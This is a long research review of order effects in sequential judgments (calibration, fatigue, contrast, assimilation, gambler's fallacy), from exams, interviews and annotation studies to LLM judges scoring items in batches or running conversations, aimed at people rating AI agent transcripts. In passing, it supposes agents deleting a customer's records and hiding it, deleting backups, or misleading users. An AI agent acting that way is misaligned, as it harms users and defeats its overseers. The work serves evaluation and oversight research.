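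If the theory is right, the effect should be stronger when the standard is vague, the series is long or the stakes are high. It should disappear when performance can be measured objectively, as with a stopwatch, or when the judge expects only one item.

Unkelbach and Memmert describe two experiments in which 85 students and 16 professors graded videos of real oral exams, in series of six. The same good and poor performances appeared first for some judges and fifth for others. Good performances got an A in 11.5% of cases when they came fifth and never when they came first. Poor performances got an F in 30.6% of cases when they came fifth and in 22.4% when they came first. Because the recordings were the same in both positions, these differences cannot be due to better exams being scheduled later or students trying harder.

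In another experiment, German soccer referees judged whether ten fouls deserved a yellow card. Referees who saw the fouls as one game, in chronological order, gave a card in 36.4% of cases, compared with 47.3% for referees who judged each foul by itself, in random order. This supports the idea that seeing items as a series makes judges more cautious, but it doesn't compare early fouls with late ones. In real Bundesliga matches, referees show noticeably fewer yellow cards in the first 15 minutes. They may be calibrating, or players may commit fewer serious fouls early in the match.

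### Memory, comparison and other explanations

Memory could produce the same pattern. A judge who scores everything at the end may remember the early items only vaguely and rate them close to average, which would lower the scores of good items and raise those of bad ones. The pattern of scores therefore can't show which explanation is right, but knowing when the judge scored each item can help.

According to *Compete last, finish first* (Marris, 2005), Eurovision judges handed in all their scores at the end of the evening until 1975, when the contest began moving to scoring after each song. Bruine de Bruin found that scores rose with position under both systems. New Wave judges also score on the spot. So the effect can arise even when judges have little time to forget earlier songs, although fading memories may add to it.

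Unkelbach and Memmert report preliminary evidence that calibration effects disappear when judges wait until the end of the series to score. But the early Eurovision juries did wait, and they still favored later songs. Bruine de Bruin suggests that judges form an impression of each act as they watch, even if they don't score it until the end. If so, delaying the scores would help only judges who can also delay forming an impression.

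Other explanations rely on comparison with earlier items. Bruine de Bruin proposed that judges look for what is new in each act. Among skilled performers the new features are mostly strengths, so scores climb. *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky when tasting options* likewise attributes a preference for the last drink to people's tendency to compare items in a sequence. Marris quotes an objection from the decision scientist Dan Ariely, who expected scores to fall where flaws are more noticeable than strengths. A rater searching agent transcripts for misconduct is in such a setting, so the late advantage of singers and skaters may not apply there.

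Zorn and Unkelbach (2023) examined two competing explanations in *Do People Avoid Extreme Judgments in the Beginning?* Calibration depends on items the judge expects to see, while contrast depends on items the judge has already seen. Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2012) isolated expectation in *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments* by stopping the experiment after a single item. All 41 judges rated the same gymnastics performance as bad, average or good. Of the 21 who expected to rate only that performance, 12 chose "bad" or "good", compared with 5 of the 20 who expected to rate eight. The judges had no earlier item to compare it with or remember, so neither contrast nor memory explains the difference. With only 17 extreme ratings in total, however, the experiment is limited evidence for a theory.

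Calibration is also unlikely to explain everything in the jury data. New Wave's effect was no weaker on the second and third days, when the judges had already heard the singers and should have known the range. Leaving out each day's first singer reduced the effect only slightly, so scores kept rising well past the opening. Judges may recalibrate each day, but something else is probably raising scores too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make* names one possible cause in its title. Growing ease would raise the scores of good and bad items alike, whereas calibration widens the gap between them.

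### Fifty tweets in a row

Unlike jurors, data annotators work through many short items, usually alone and with little at stake in any one of them. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) studied 908 American crowdworkers who each labeled up to 50 tweets. The workers marked whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. The researchers randomly divided 3,000 tweets into batches and randomized the order within each batch.

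Annotators became less likely to label tweets as hate speech or offensive language as they worked through a batch. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hate speech and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive language. Across the whole dataset, annotators applied the hate speech label roughly 30% of the time and the offensive language label roughly 56% of the time.

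Calibration would predict the opposite. If "hate speech" is the extreme category, annotators should use it sparingly at first and more often later, as referees do with yellow cards. The crowdworkers had read a tutorial with examples of each kind of tweet, which may have shown them the range in advance. They also had little reason to worry about being inconsistent.

Beck and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom. Simple carelessness doesn't fit the results well, because an annotator clicking at random would label about half the tweets as hate speech, which would raise the 30% rate. Fatigue would have to make annotators answer "no" more often, perhaps because they stop looking for reasons to answer "yes". Insults may also seem less severe after annotators have read forty of them. The study can't show which explanation is right, because all 15 annotators of a tweet saw it in the same position,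 after the same tweets.

The shared order also makes the results less certain than they appear. The published standard errors are about what 44,550 independent annotations would give, but there were only 3,000 tweets, 60 at each position. If two annotations of the same tweet correlate at 0.3, the standard errors should be about 2.3 times as large. The decline for offensive language would still be about 2.5 standard errors from zero, but the decline for hate speech would be only about 1.7 standard errors from zero, which chance could plausibly produce. Giving each annotator a different random order would avoid this problem and let researchers compare annotations of the same tweet at different positions.

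### The order and layout of the questions

The tweets came from an experiment in an earlier paper by largely the same team, *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), which varied how annotators received the two questions. The shares of yes answers were as follows.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
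| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Annotators applied the fewest offensive-language and hate-speech labels when both questions were on one screen. Kern and colleagues think some annotators may have ticked one box instead of all that applied. When annotators went through the batch twice, they answered yes less often to whichever question came second, by 4.6 points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. This fits with fatigue, but Kern and colleagues did not test for it, and the first question may also have changed how people understood the second.

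With two screens per tweet, asking about hate speech second lowered the share of tweets labeled as hate speech by only 1.4 points. An earlier study that Kern and colleagues cite found a drop of about seven points, from 46.6% to 39.3%. The direction was the same in both studies, but the size of the effect evidently doesn't generalize from one project to another.

The layout also affected models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained a separate BERT model (an older language model often used to classify text) on each layout's labels and tested each model on labels from all five layouts. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive and negative cases) ranged from 77.2% for the one-screen layout to 80.2% for the best layout. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% for the layout that asked about hate speech second on each tweet to 70.4% for the best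 layout.

These gaps are modest. By another common measure of performance, the layout used to collect the test labels made more difference than the layout used to collect the training labels. An LLM judge checked against human labels may look better or worse depending on how the labelers saw the questions.

### From tweets and exams to long transcripts

The oral exams are the closest match to transcripts in this literature. Each exam is a conversation of several questions and answers that receives a single grade, and six exams make a series. *PERSONAJUDGE* used batches of a similar size, with ten conversations each. A rater who scores a handful of long conversations from 1 to 5 has a vague standard and few examples, so calibration could well matter. In theory, calibration should have a weaker effect in a short series, but the first transcript is also a larger share of a short series, a fifth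 of a batch of five compared with a fiftieth of a batch of fifty.

The worst case for safety work is a serious violation in the first transcript. If a rater must mark each of six agent runs as harmless, concerning or severe, and the first shows the agent deleting a customer's records and hiding it, the rater may choose "concerning" to save "severe" for something worse. In the exam experiments, poor performances received about a quarter fewer F grades when they came first than when they came fifth.

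Calibration should affect pairwise judging less, because a rater who only picks the better of two transcripts has no extreme category to avoid. The problem could return if the rater also has to say whether that transcript is "slightly" or "much" better. Fatigue can affect both methods, and in pairwise judging it would probably make choices more random.

The tweet results are much harder to apply to transcripts. If annotators change their standard a little with each item, the decline that Beck and colleagues measured comes to less than half a percentage point over five transcripts. If they change it with time or the amount they have read, one transcript could change it more than the whole batch of tweets. Fifty tweets at the maximum length of 280 characters total 14,000 characters, and many agent runs are longer.

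Long transcripts also change how question order affects ratings. Kern and colleagues' annotators could reread a tweet in seconds for each question. A rater who scores an hour-long agent run for honesty, then helpfulness, then clarity probably won't read it three times, so the later scores will depend more on memory and on the earlier scores. Padolsey found slightly lower clarity scores when model judges scored clarity last, even though the judges had the full text in front of them.

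## How one item changes the score a person gives the next

Suppose a rater gives an excellent transcript 9 out of 10 and then reads a mediocre one. The mediocre transcript may look worse by comparison, or the 9 may stay in the rater's mind and pull the next score up. When a score moves away from the preceding item or its score, the effect is called contrast, and when it moves towards them, it is called assimilation. Both depend on what came just before, not on how far into the session the rater is.

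Contrast and assimilation can happen at the same time, because the previous transcript's true quality and the score the rater gave it can each affect the next score. The next score can move towards the previous score (assimilation) and away from the previous transcript's true quality (contrast).

### A regression that separates the effects

Psychologists developed a method for separating the two influences in experiments on simple perceptions such as loudness. Matthews and Stewart (2009), in *Psychophysics and the judgment of price*, applied it to more complex judgments. For transcripts, the regression would be

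current score = c + a × current quality + b × previous quality + d × previous score + error.

A negative b means contrast with the previous transcript, and a positive d means assimilation to the previous score. Suppose c = 1, a = 0.7, b = −0.1 and d = 0.2, and the current transcript has a quality of 5 on a ten-point scale.

| Quality of the previous transcript | Score the rater gave it | Score for the current transcript |
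| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 9 | 5.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.4 |

Raising the previous transcript's quality from 5 to 9 while its score stays the same lowers the current transcript's score by 0.4 points. Raising the previous score from 5 to 9 while the quality stays the same raises the current score by 0.8. If both go up, the current score rises by 0.4.

Many studies include only one of the two influences. If a study leaves out the previous score, it measures the total effect of the previous transcript's quality. Each extra point of quality directly lowers the next score by 0.1, but it also raises the previous score by 0.7 on average, which adds 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 to the next score. The total is +0.04, so the study would report slight assimilation. If b were −0.3, the total would be −0.16 and the study would report contrast, even though the effect of the previous score was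 just as strong. If a study instead leaves out the previous transcript's quality, its estimate for the previous score includes some of the contrast effect. Two studies can therefore report opposite signs without contradicting each other.

A positive d could also arise without any score influencing the next. If a rater is lenient for twenty minutes and then strict for twenty minutes, neighboring scores will be alike.

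### Prices, faces and ringtones

Matthews and Stewart asked 25 people to guess the prices of 100 Ikea chairs from photographs, in a different random order for each person. When the previous guess was twice as high, the next was about 12% higher. When the previous chair really cost twice as much but the guess for it was the same, the next guess was about 2% lower. This contrast effect was weak, and it was statistically significant on average but in only two of the 25 people individually. Together, the two effects imply slight assimilation, with the next guess 3 or 4% higher after a chair that cost twice as much. The previous chair's price and the guess for it explained 3.7% of the variation in guesses, while the current chair's own price explained 49%.

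Two further experiments, with 28 people in each, used women's shoes. In one, people got no feedback. A previous guess £10 higher raised the next guess by £1.62, and a previous true price £10 higher lowered it by 49p. In the other, people saw the true price after every guess. The effect of the previous guess fell to 46p, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the contrast effect became assimilation, with a previous true price £10 higher raising the next guess by 58p. Feedback made guesses more accurate, but the previous item still explained almost as much of the variation (3.6%, compared with 3.9% without feedback). People apparently still used the last shoe as a reference point, but relied on its true price instead of their own guess.

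The feedback result also makes it less likely that people were just repeating themselves or were reluctant to move far along the scale, because seeing the true price should then have made little difference. A slowly drifting standard should also have linked each guess to the one two items earlier, but Matthews and Stewart found no such link in either shoe experiment.

Huang, He and colleagues (2018) found both effects in ratings of how attractive faces were and how pleasant ringtones were (*Sequential biases on subjective judgments*). Feedback removed the contrast there too but only weakened the assimilation, so the two studies disagree on whether feedback can eliminate the previous score's influence. The conditions without feedback are usually the relevant ones for transcripts, because a rater who never learns a correct score has only the previous transcript and their own score for it to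 go by.

Guessing a price from a photograph takes seconds, and the effects could well be different when each item takes half an hour to read.

### Interviews for scholarships and jobs

Interviews are much closer to long transcripts, because an evaluator spends a long time on each candidate and then sums up a conversation in one number. In *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024) analyzed two large sets of high-stakes interviews.

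The larger set came from a German scholarship program for top students. At each two-day workshop, eight evaluators interviewed twelve candidates apiece and rated them from 1 to 10, where 8 or more counted as a vote to admit. The data include 29,466 ratings from 312 workshops. The other set came from a consulting company, where trained interviewers usually saw three applicants a day and rated them on a three-point scale. It covers 8,423 interviews. Neither organization set a daily quota, so saying yes to one candidate didn't leave fewer places for the next.

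To estimate the effect of the previous candidate, Radbruch and Schiprowski needed an order unrelated to candidates' quality and a measure of quality that did not come from the same evaluator. The scholarship program assigned candidates to evaluators and time slots by a fixed schedule based on arbitrary numbers. At the company, the personnel department set the schedule, and statistical checks showed no sign that good candidates tended to follow good or bad ones. They measured each candidate's quality by averaging the candidate's two other ratings, which came from evaluators who had seen the candidate separately and after different candidates.

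This measure is rough, and its correlation with the evaluator's own rating was only 0.36 in the scholarship program and 0.25 at the company. The researchers therefore compared the effect of the previous candidate's quality with that of the current candidate's, since the roughness weakens both estimates.

Candidates got lower ratings when the person before them was better. In the scholarship program, raising the previous candidate's quality by one standard deviation lowered the rating about 25% as much as reducing the candidate's own quality by the same amount. At the company, the figure was about 45%. Other ways of measuring quality gave 18–28% for the scholarship program and 42–53% for the company. The analysis did not hold the previous rating fixed, so these figures show the total effect. If a high previous rating also pulled the next one up, the contrast effect was strong enough to outweigh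 it.

After a yes vote, the next candidate was about 15% less likely to get one in the scholarship program, where evaluators voted yes in 37% of interviews, and 40% less likely at the company, where they voted yes in 30%. Those are drops of about 6 percentage points in the program and at least 12 at the company. Final decisions were also affected. If the previous candidate in one of a candidate's two interviews got an additional yes vote, that candidate's chance of admission or a job offer fell by about a fifth.

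In the scholarship program, strong candidates anywhere in an evaluator's schedule lowered the ratings of the others, but the immediately preceding candidate had about three times the influence of the average other candidate. Even people interviewed later had some effect, because evaluators settled their ratings only after the last interview. Being able to revise ratings didn't remove the contrast. The previous candidate's influence weakened as the evaluator saw more candidates, and it also tended to be weaker when breaks between interviews were longer. Neither experience at earlier workshops nor the program's attempt to inform evaluators about the problem made a difference.

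Contrast was stronger when the two candidates were of the same gender or had studied similar subjects. Radbruch and Schiprowski's explanation is that evaluators judge each candidate against the ones they remember, and recent and similar candidates come to mind most easily. Evaluators at the company held only three interviews a day, so they had few other recent candidates to compare against, which may be why the previous candidate had a larger effect there. Raters of long agent runs also see only a few items a day, often several attempts at the same task, so if this explanation is right, they should show strong contrast too.

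### Gymnastics, diving and oral exams

Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, found that gymnasts at the 2004 Athens Olympics scored higher after a high-scoring predecessor, an effect called assimilation. They argued that the direction of the effect, toward the previous score or away from it, depends on whether judges see the two performances as similar or different.

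However, the gymnasts at Athens did not perform in random order, so neighbors may have earned similar scores simply because they were of similar ability. Joustra and colleagues studied finals with a random order and found no relationship between a gymnast's execution score and the previous gymnast's, for men or women. Kurt Rotthoff had also failed to reproduce the Athens result in 2015. The Athens data are therefore poor evidence for assimilation. The later null results don't prove that judges ignored the previous routine, because contrast with the routine and assimilation to its score could have canceled out.

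*Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* (Kramer, 2017) found a contrast effect at the 2012 and 2016 Games. Divers scored higher when the performance before theirs was poor and lower when it was good. Placing divers of similar ability next to each other would have produced the opposite pattern.

Experiments better support the idea that similarity determines whether a score moves toward the previous one or away from it. According to Mussweiler's *'Everything is relative'*, a judge who looks for similarities between two people notices evidence that they are alike and gives them similar scores, while a judge who looks for differences notices evidence of those and scores them further apart.

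Haar's *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments* (2004) tested how one grade affects the next, using material unusually close to transcripts. In three experiments, participants played a teacher grading two students from written or recorded exams. The first student did either well or badly. Beforehand, a seemingly unrelated task had led participants to look for either similarities or differences. Those looking for similarities tended to grade the second student closer to the first (assimilation), while those looking for differences tended to grade the second further from the first (contrast). Assimilation was stronger across the three experiments, and Haar regards it as the default.

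In the interviews, similar candidates produced more contrast, which doesn't fit this neatly. Perhaps a shared background reminds the evaluator of the earlier candidate, and whether the next score moves toward or away from the earlier one then depends on what the evaluator is looking for. A selection interview is meant to find differences between people who all look good on paper. This would reconcile the findings, but neither study tested it. Haar's participants graded only two students in these experiments, so the results don't show what happens in a longer series.

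In Haar's later experiments, participants questioned virtual students and asked harder questions when they expected a student to do well. This bias weakened as answers came in. Someone who tests AI agents themselves, instead of reading finished transcripts, may likewise give an agent a harder test after seeing the previous one do very well. The harder test would produce a different transcript, and careful scoring afterwards cannot undo that difference.

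### Decisions that alternate too often

Both contrast and the gambler's fallacy can make a rater say no after a yes. People expect even short random sequences to look balanced, so after three heads in a row they feel that tails is due. Similarly, a rater who believes that about half of all transcripts are acceptable may feel, after accepting three in a row, that the next one probably isn't acceptable.

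Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* that three groups of professionals were less likely to say yes if their previous decision was a yes, a pattern called negative autocorrelation. Asylum judges in 150,357 American cases were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting the previous request, and umpires in 1.5 million baseball pitches were 1.5 points less likely to call a strike after calling one (Chicago Booth Review, *CBR Briefing #46*). Loan officers in an experiment in India were 8 points less likely to approve a loan after approving one if they were paid the same amount for every approval, but the effect was much weaker if their pay depended more on being right (Chicago Booth Review, *What's Next, Heads or Tails?*).

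The gambler's fallacy should matter most in borderline cases. Suppose a rater normally thinks the next transcript has a 50% chance of being good, but only a 45% chance if they have just passed one. If the evidence in the next transcript favors neither verdict, the rater will lean towards failing it. If the evidence is 20 times as likely for a good transcript as for a bad one, the rater's confidence that it is good will be 94% instead of 95%.

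Contrast depends on how good the previous item was, while the gambler's fallacy depends on the verdict it received. If a rater has just passed a transcript, contrast will make the next one fare worse after a superb transcript than after one that barely passed. With the gambler's fallacy alone, the quality of the passed transcript will make no difference. Records of yes-or-no decisions usually don't include a measure of how good each case was, so researchers can rarely use them to tell the two effects apart.

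Chen and colleagues consider the gambler's fallacy the best explanation of their results, partly because the effect grew after several decisions in the same direction, but they could not completely rule out contrast. Radbruch and Schiprowski concluded that contrast better explains their interview results. A candidate's strength on one criterion affected the next candidate's score on that criterion more than on others, as one would expect if evaluators were comparing the two people. Their tests ruled out simple versions of the gambler's fallacy, though a more complicated version could still explain part of the effect.

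### Paid annotators

Annotation data show both patterns. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) reanalyzed several datasets of crowdworkers' judgments. They controlled for the right answer and tested whether each judgment still depended on the one before it.

In two of the tasks, workers chose between two possible answers. They decided whether one sentence followed from another in the first task, and which of two events came first in the second. Workers with at least 60% accuracy were less likely to give an answer if they had just given it than if they had just given the other one. The odds were about 16% lower in the sentence task and 43% lower in the event task. As with the asylum decisions, this could be either contrast or the gambler's fallacy.

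The pattern reversed when workers rated translations on a 100-point slider. A previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next by 0.03 standard deviations among the most reliable workers and by 0.19 among workers who had failed the quality checks. The slider returned to the middle for every item, so workers weren't just leaving it where it was. For the reliable workers, the effect fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they were still learning to use the scale at first. A fourth task, rating the emotions in news headlines, showed no clear effect once the researchers had removed unreliable workers.

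The figure of 0.03 probably understates the effect. All workers saw a batch of translations in the same order, and Mathur and colleagues used the workers' average score as the measure of true quality. Any bias the workers shared was therefore included in that measure, and the regression could not detect it. A simpler comparison gave a larger difference, with translations scoring 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one. The gap was still 0.12 when the researchers averaged 15 workers' scores. But this comparison did not adjust for the quality of the second translation, so some of the gap may exist because better translations happened to follow high-scoring ones.

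One annotator of longer texts suspected something like a contrast effect in their own ratings. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators rated 1,000 texts of up to 6,000 characters from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again, mostly ones that had caused strong disagreement. In an interview afterwards, one said that several subjective texts in a row may have made them look for signs of objectivity and rate the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have.

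The annotator's account fits Mussweiler's idea of a judge who looks for differences, and it suggests a run of similar texts can prompt a judge to do so. But it is only one person's recollection, and Gailit and colleagues did not measure the effect. The two annotators' new scores correlated with their earlier ones at only 0.58 and 0.42. Different neighboring texts could explain some of this inconsistency, but so could the difficulty of the chosen texts.

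### A mediocre transcript after an excellent one

Contrast is more likely if the rater remembers the excellent transcript vividly, the two agents attempted the same task, and the rater's job is to sort good from bad. The interview results suggest that if the excellent transcript is two standard deviations better than average, the mediocre one's score will drop roughly as much as if its own quality were 0.5 to 0.9 standard deviations lower. These numbers come from live interviews with people, so they are at most a starting point for transcripts.

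Assimilation is more likely when the rater is unsure what a 6 or a 7 means and chooses a number by adjusting the last one. A fine-grained scale probably encourages this, as the translation scores suggest. The quality gap between the two transcripts also matters. In the shoe experiment without feedback, the link between successive guesses weakened as the two prices moved apart. A 9 should therefore raise the next score more if that transcript deserves an 8 than if it deserves a 5.

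A person who reads an obviously mediocre transcript after an obviously excellent one is therefore more likely to score it too low than too high. The same reasoning applies to misconduct. An agent that misleads a user about a small matter will probably look less worrying right after a transcript in which another agent deleted a company's backups.

A team can use the regression to check its own raters if several people score the same transcripts in different random orders. The other raters' average score then measures a transcript's quality without the bias of any one order. To have an 80% chance of detecting a score shift of 0.1 standard deviations for each standard deviation in the previous transcript's quality, a team would need around 800 scores, or somewhat fewer if the quality measure predicts the scores well. Adding the previous score to the regression shows whether a total effect is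 small because contrast and assimilation cancel each other out.

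## Language models that judge many items in one conversation

A person who has read thirty-nine transcripts in an afternoon can't choose to forget them before reading the fortieth. A language model doesn't get tired, and it sees earlier transcripts only if the developer includes them in the text sent with each call. If that text contains only the instructions and one transcript, session order cannot affect the verdict.

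A model judge has a session only when a developer puts several items into one context. In a running conversation, the items arrive one per turn, and each request includes all the earlier items and verdicts. In a batched prompt, the items arrive together and the model writes a list of verdicts. Developers batch items to save money, since they don't have to pay for the same instructions with every item. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites work by Pipal and colleagues in which batches of 25 to 100 texts cut costs by more than 80% and accuracy by less than 2 points for most current models.

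A model writes its verdicts from left to right, and each one can depend on everything already in the context. For k items with texts x and verdicts y_1 to y_k,

P(y_1, …, y_k | x) = P(y_1 | x) × P(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × P(y_k | x, y_1, …, y_(k−1)).

When a model judges a batch of 25 items, its verdict on item 12 can depend on the other 24 texts and on its 11 earlier verdicts. A running conversation differs in that the model gives its verdict on each item before it sees the later ones.

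### Relevance scores after good and bad documents

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested whether the quality of the first passages in a batch changes the scores models give to later ones, an effect called threshold priming. The models scored each passage from 0 to 3 for how well it answered a search query. Every batch ended with four or eight passages whose correct score was 2. These same passages came after either excellent ones (correct score 3) or irrelevant ones (correct score 0). The researchers used ten queries, with 20 random draws for each.

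GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B gave the final passages lower scores after excellent passages than after irrelevant ones, which is a contrast effect. With four opening and four final passages, the difference was statistically significant for eight or nine of the ten queries, depending on the model. Llama 2 70B also showed contrast with four of each, but no clear effect with four opening and eight final passages, and slight assimilation with eight of each (p = 0.049). The evidence for that reversal is weak because the draws reused passages. One query had only 15 passages with a correct score of 2, so the 20 draws were far from independent.

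The direction of the effect matches what Scholer and colleagues found in human assessors, who scored documents higher after starting with poor ones. The comparison between excellent and irrelevant openings had no neutral baseline, so it is unclear whether good openings lowered the later scores or bad ones raised them. The models tested are also old. *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) extends the design to 39 queries and to final passages with a correct score of 1, and tests whether giving the model a simulated personality weakens the effect.

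### Verdicts after a run of "yes" or "no"

The largest study of running conversations is *AMEL* (short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"), in which Temkit made 84,088 calls. Temkit asked models whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was a healthy choice. The test item followed 5, 10, 20 or 50 turns about other items of the same kind, with verdicts already filled in. These earlier verdicts were correct, and in each conversation they were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly balanced.

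Chance accounts for part of the 15.3% flip rate, but it doesn't explain why the shifts favored one direction. The shift was about twice as large for items the model had been most uncertain about in fresh conversations (d = −0.36) as for items it had always answered the same way.

The models' uncertainty predicted these shifts better than Temkit's opinion of which items were ambiguous. In 79% of the comparisons involving "ambiguous" items, the model had given the same answer every time in fresh conversations. A developer therefore can't identify the items prone to these shifts just by reading them.

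Ten of the twelve models showed a statistically significant shift. Among OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the larger ones shifted less, with |d| falling from 0.34 for GPT-4.1 Nano to 0.17 for GPT-5.2, and from 0.22 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among Google's models, the larger one shifted more (0.18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro), but Temkit had far less data on them.

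### More "yes" or more "no"?

Temkit concludes that any history, even a balanced one, makes models answer "no" more often. The paper's own numbers point the other way.

Temkit's bias score for each item is the share of answers that match a target answer after a history, minus the share that match it in fresh conversations. The target is "no" after mostly-"no" and balanced histories, and "yes" after mostly-"yes" histories. A negative score after a mostly-"no" history means the model answered "no" less often than in fresh conversations.

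| History | Average bias score | Meaning under the definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly "no" | −0.11 | "Yes" is 11 points more common |
| Balanced | −0.10 | "Yes" is 10 points more common |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.05 | "Yes" is 5 points more common |

By this definition, "yes" became more common after every kind of history, by about 9 points on average. The overall average of about 5 points understates the change because a shift towards "yes" counts as negative in the first two rows and positive in the third.

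The formula in the paper is unlikely to be a mistake, though Temkit's conclusion would be right if the scores measured the change in "yes" answers after every history. Several details support the formula. For example, an appendix lists five forum comments that GPT-4.1 Nano called inappropriate in all ten fresh conversations and appropriate in all ten conversations with a mostly-"no" history. Their scores are −1, as the formula implies, while the change in "yes" answers would be +1.

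Temkit also measured the probability that GPT-4.1 Nano would begin its answer to the code question with "Yes". This probability averaged 0.13 in fresh conversations and rose after both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories. In a separate check on the same model and question, with settings that make answers less random, the bias score after a mostly-"no" history was −0.28, although the share of "yes" answers could hardly have fallen by 28 points from a starting level near 13%.

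Temkit summarizes an earlier version of the results in the project's code repository as assimilation, with models moving towards whichever answer was more common in the history. The signed scores contradict this for mostly-"no" histories. For now, the better-supported reading is that a history made the models answer "yes" more often. Counting the "yes" and "no" answers in the released data would settle the question.

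"Yes" meant approval in all three questions, so the models may have become more lenient, or they may just have favored the word. Temkit asked two models the reverse question ("Should this code be rejected?") but compared only the sizes of the shifts, not their directions. The direction matters because a developer who mistakenly believed that long sessions made a judge too strict might lower the bar for approval and make a lenient judge worse.

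Answers that were neither a clear "yes" nor a clear "no" add some uncertainty. They made up 7.1% of all answers, 9.7% of those in fresh conversations, and 6.3% to 7.4% of those after the different histories. Most came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, which often gave conditional answers. Temkit recalculated the overall effect under the two most extreme assumptions about what these answers would have been, which gave values of d from −0.025 to −0.32. The overall effect stayed at −0.17 when Opus was left out.

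The sign never changes within that range, but −0.025 is practically zero, and chance could easily produce it with the equivalent of only 870 independent comparisons. Temkit's description of this check also conflicts with the formula. Temkit says the assumption shrinks the effect, but under the formula it should make a negative score more negative. The description fits Temkit's stated conclusion better than the formula does, so the direction of the effect remains somewhat uncertain.

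### Five turns or fifty

The number of turns in the history had almost no correlation with the bias score, and five turns shifted the answers about as much as fifty. Temkit's explanation is that a model recognizes the prevailing verdict within a few turns and is then no longer influenced by further examples.

Temkit tested whether the position of those examples matters by giving GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B 50-turn histories before the code question. Five turns were slanted towards "no" and the other 45 were balanced. The average bias score was −0.36 when the slanted turns came at the start, −0.39 when they came at the end and −0.38 when they were spread throughout. It was −0.32 after five slanted turns alone and −0.39 after 50 mostly-"no" turns.

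Temkit concludes that any five slanted turns are enough to shift answers, wherever they appear, but the results fit a simpler explanation, that having any history of verdicts matters more than what those verdicts were. In the main experiment, balanced histories shifted answers nearly as much as mostly-"no" ones. The 45 balanced turns could therefore have produced most of the shift by themselves, in which case moving the five slanted turns would have made little difference even if position mattered a great deal.

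In real use, the earlier verdicts come from the model itself. Temkit tested this by having GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3.5 4B judge all 21 items for each question in one conversation. When good items came first and bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by about two thirds of the way through. A perfect judge would also say "no" to the bad items at the end, so this rise isn't evidence of drift. The average bias score was −0.015 in this order and −0.116 when good and bad items alternated, even though that order showed no clear drift.

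### Twenty-five items in one prompt

Xie and Alanwar ran the most careful test of batched prompts. They used 2,000 items for each of three tasks: rating how harmful social-media comments were, grading short answers to science questions, and guessing the star rating that came with a review. Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone and in several random batches of 25. For example, Qwen3-4B marked one student answer correct when it was alone, partly correct in two batches, and correct in a third. In one of the two batches that lowered the grade, rewording the instructions didn't change the verdict.

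Moving items to new random batches changed 11–22% of decisions about harm and student answers. Small changes to a batched prompt, such as renaming the item labels or rewording the instructions, changed at most 8.4%. For four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 6–15% of decisions. The figure was only 3–4% for star ratings, where most reviews were easy to classify.

Smaller batches helped only somewhat. When models judged five items per prompt, 9–16% of their decisions on harm and student answers differed from their decisions on the same items alone, compared with 12–23% for fifty items. As in *AMEL*, most of the effect appeared with only a few neighboring items. Decisions changed more often when the model had been unsure when judging the item alone (14–38%) than when it had been sure (6–21%).

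Accuracy barely registered the problem. The chance that a judge ranked a positive item above a negative one changed by no more than 0.033 between single and batched judging for the five main models. If two sets of verdicts have error rates e_A and e_B, and e_AB is the share of items that both get wrong, then

flip rate = e_A + e_B − 2 × e_AB.

Two sets of decisions about the same items can each be wrong on 20% of the items, with both wrong on 12%, and disagree on 16%. A developer who checked only accuracy would see that the two sets were equally accurate but miss that 16% of the decisions depended on the batch.

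Small shifts in an underlying score can also produce many flips. Xie and Alanwar assume that a judge has a normally distributed score for each item and says "yes" when it exceeds a cutoff. With the cutoff at the median, if the batch accounts for a share D of the variation in scores, two random batches will disagree on a proportion of items equal to

arccos(1 − D) / π.

This gives flips in 4.5% of decisions when D is 1% and in 14.4% when D is 10%. For small D, the share of decisions that flip grows with the square root of D, so removing three quarters of the batch's influence only halves that share.

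The researchers kept some features of a batch fixed while changing others to find out which ones matter. On the scale of underlying scores, the order of an item's neighbors explained 42–69% of the difference between random batches, and the item's own position explained 9–32%. In a more precise experiment, the choice of items in the batch explained 11–22%. The models' verdicts changed when the same items were reshuffled, so the models were not responding only to the overall mix of the batch.

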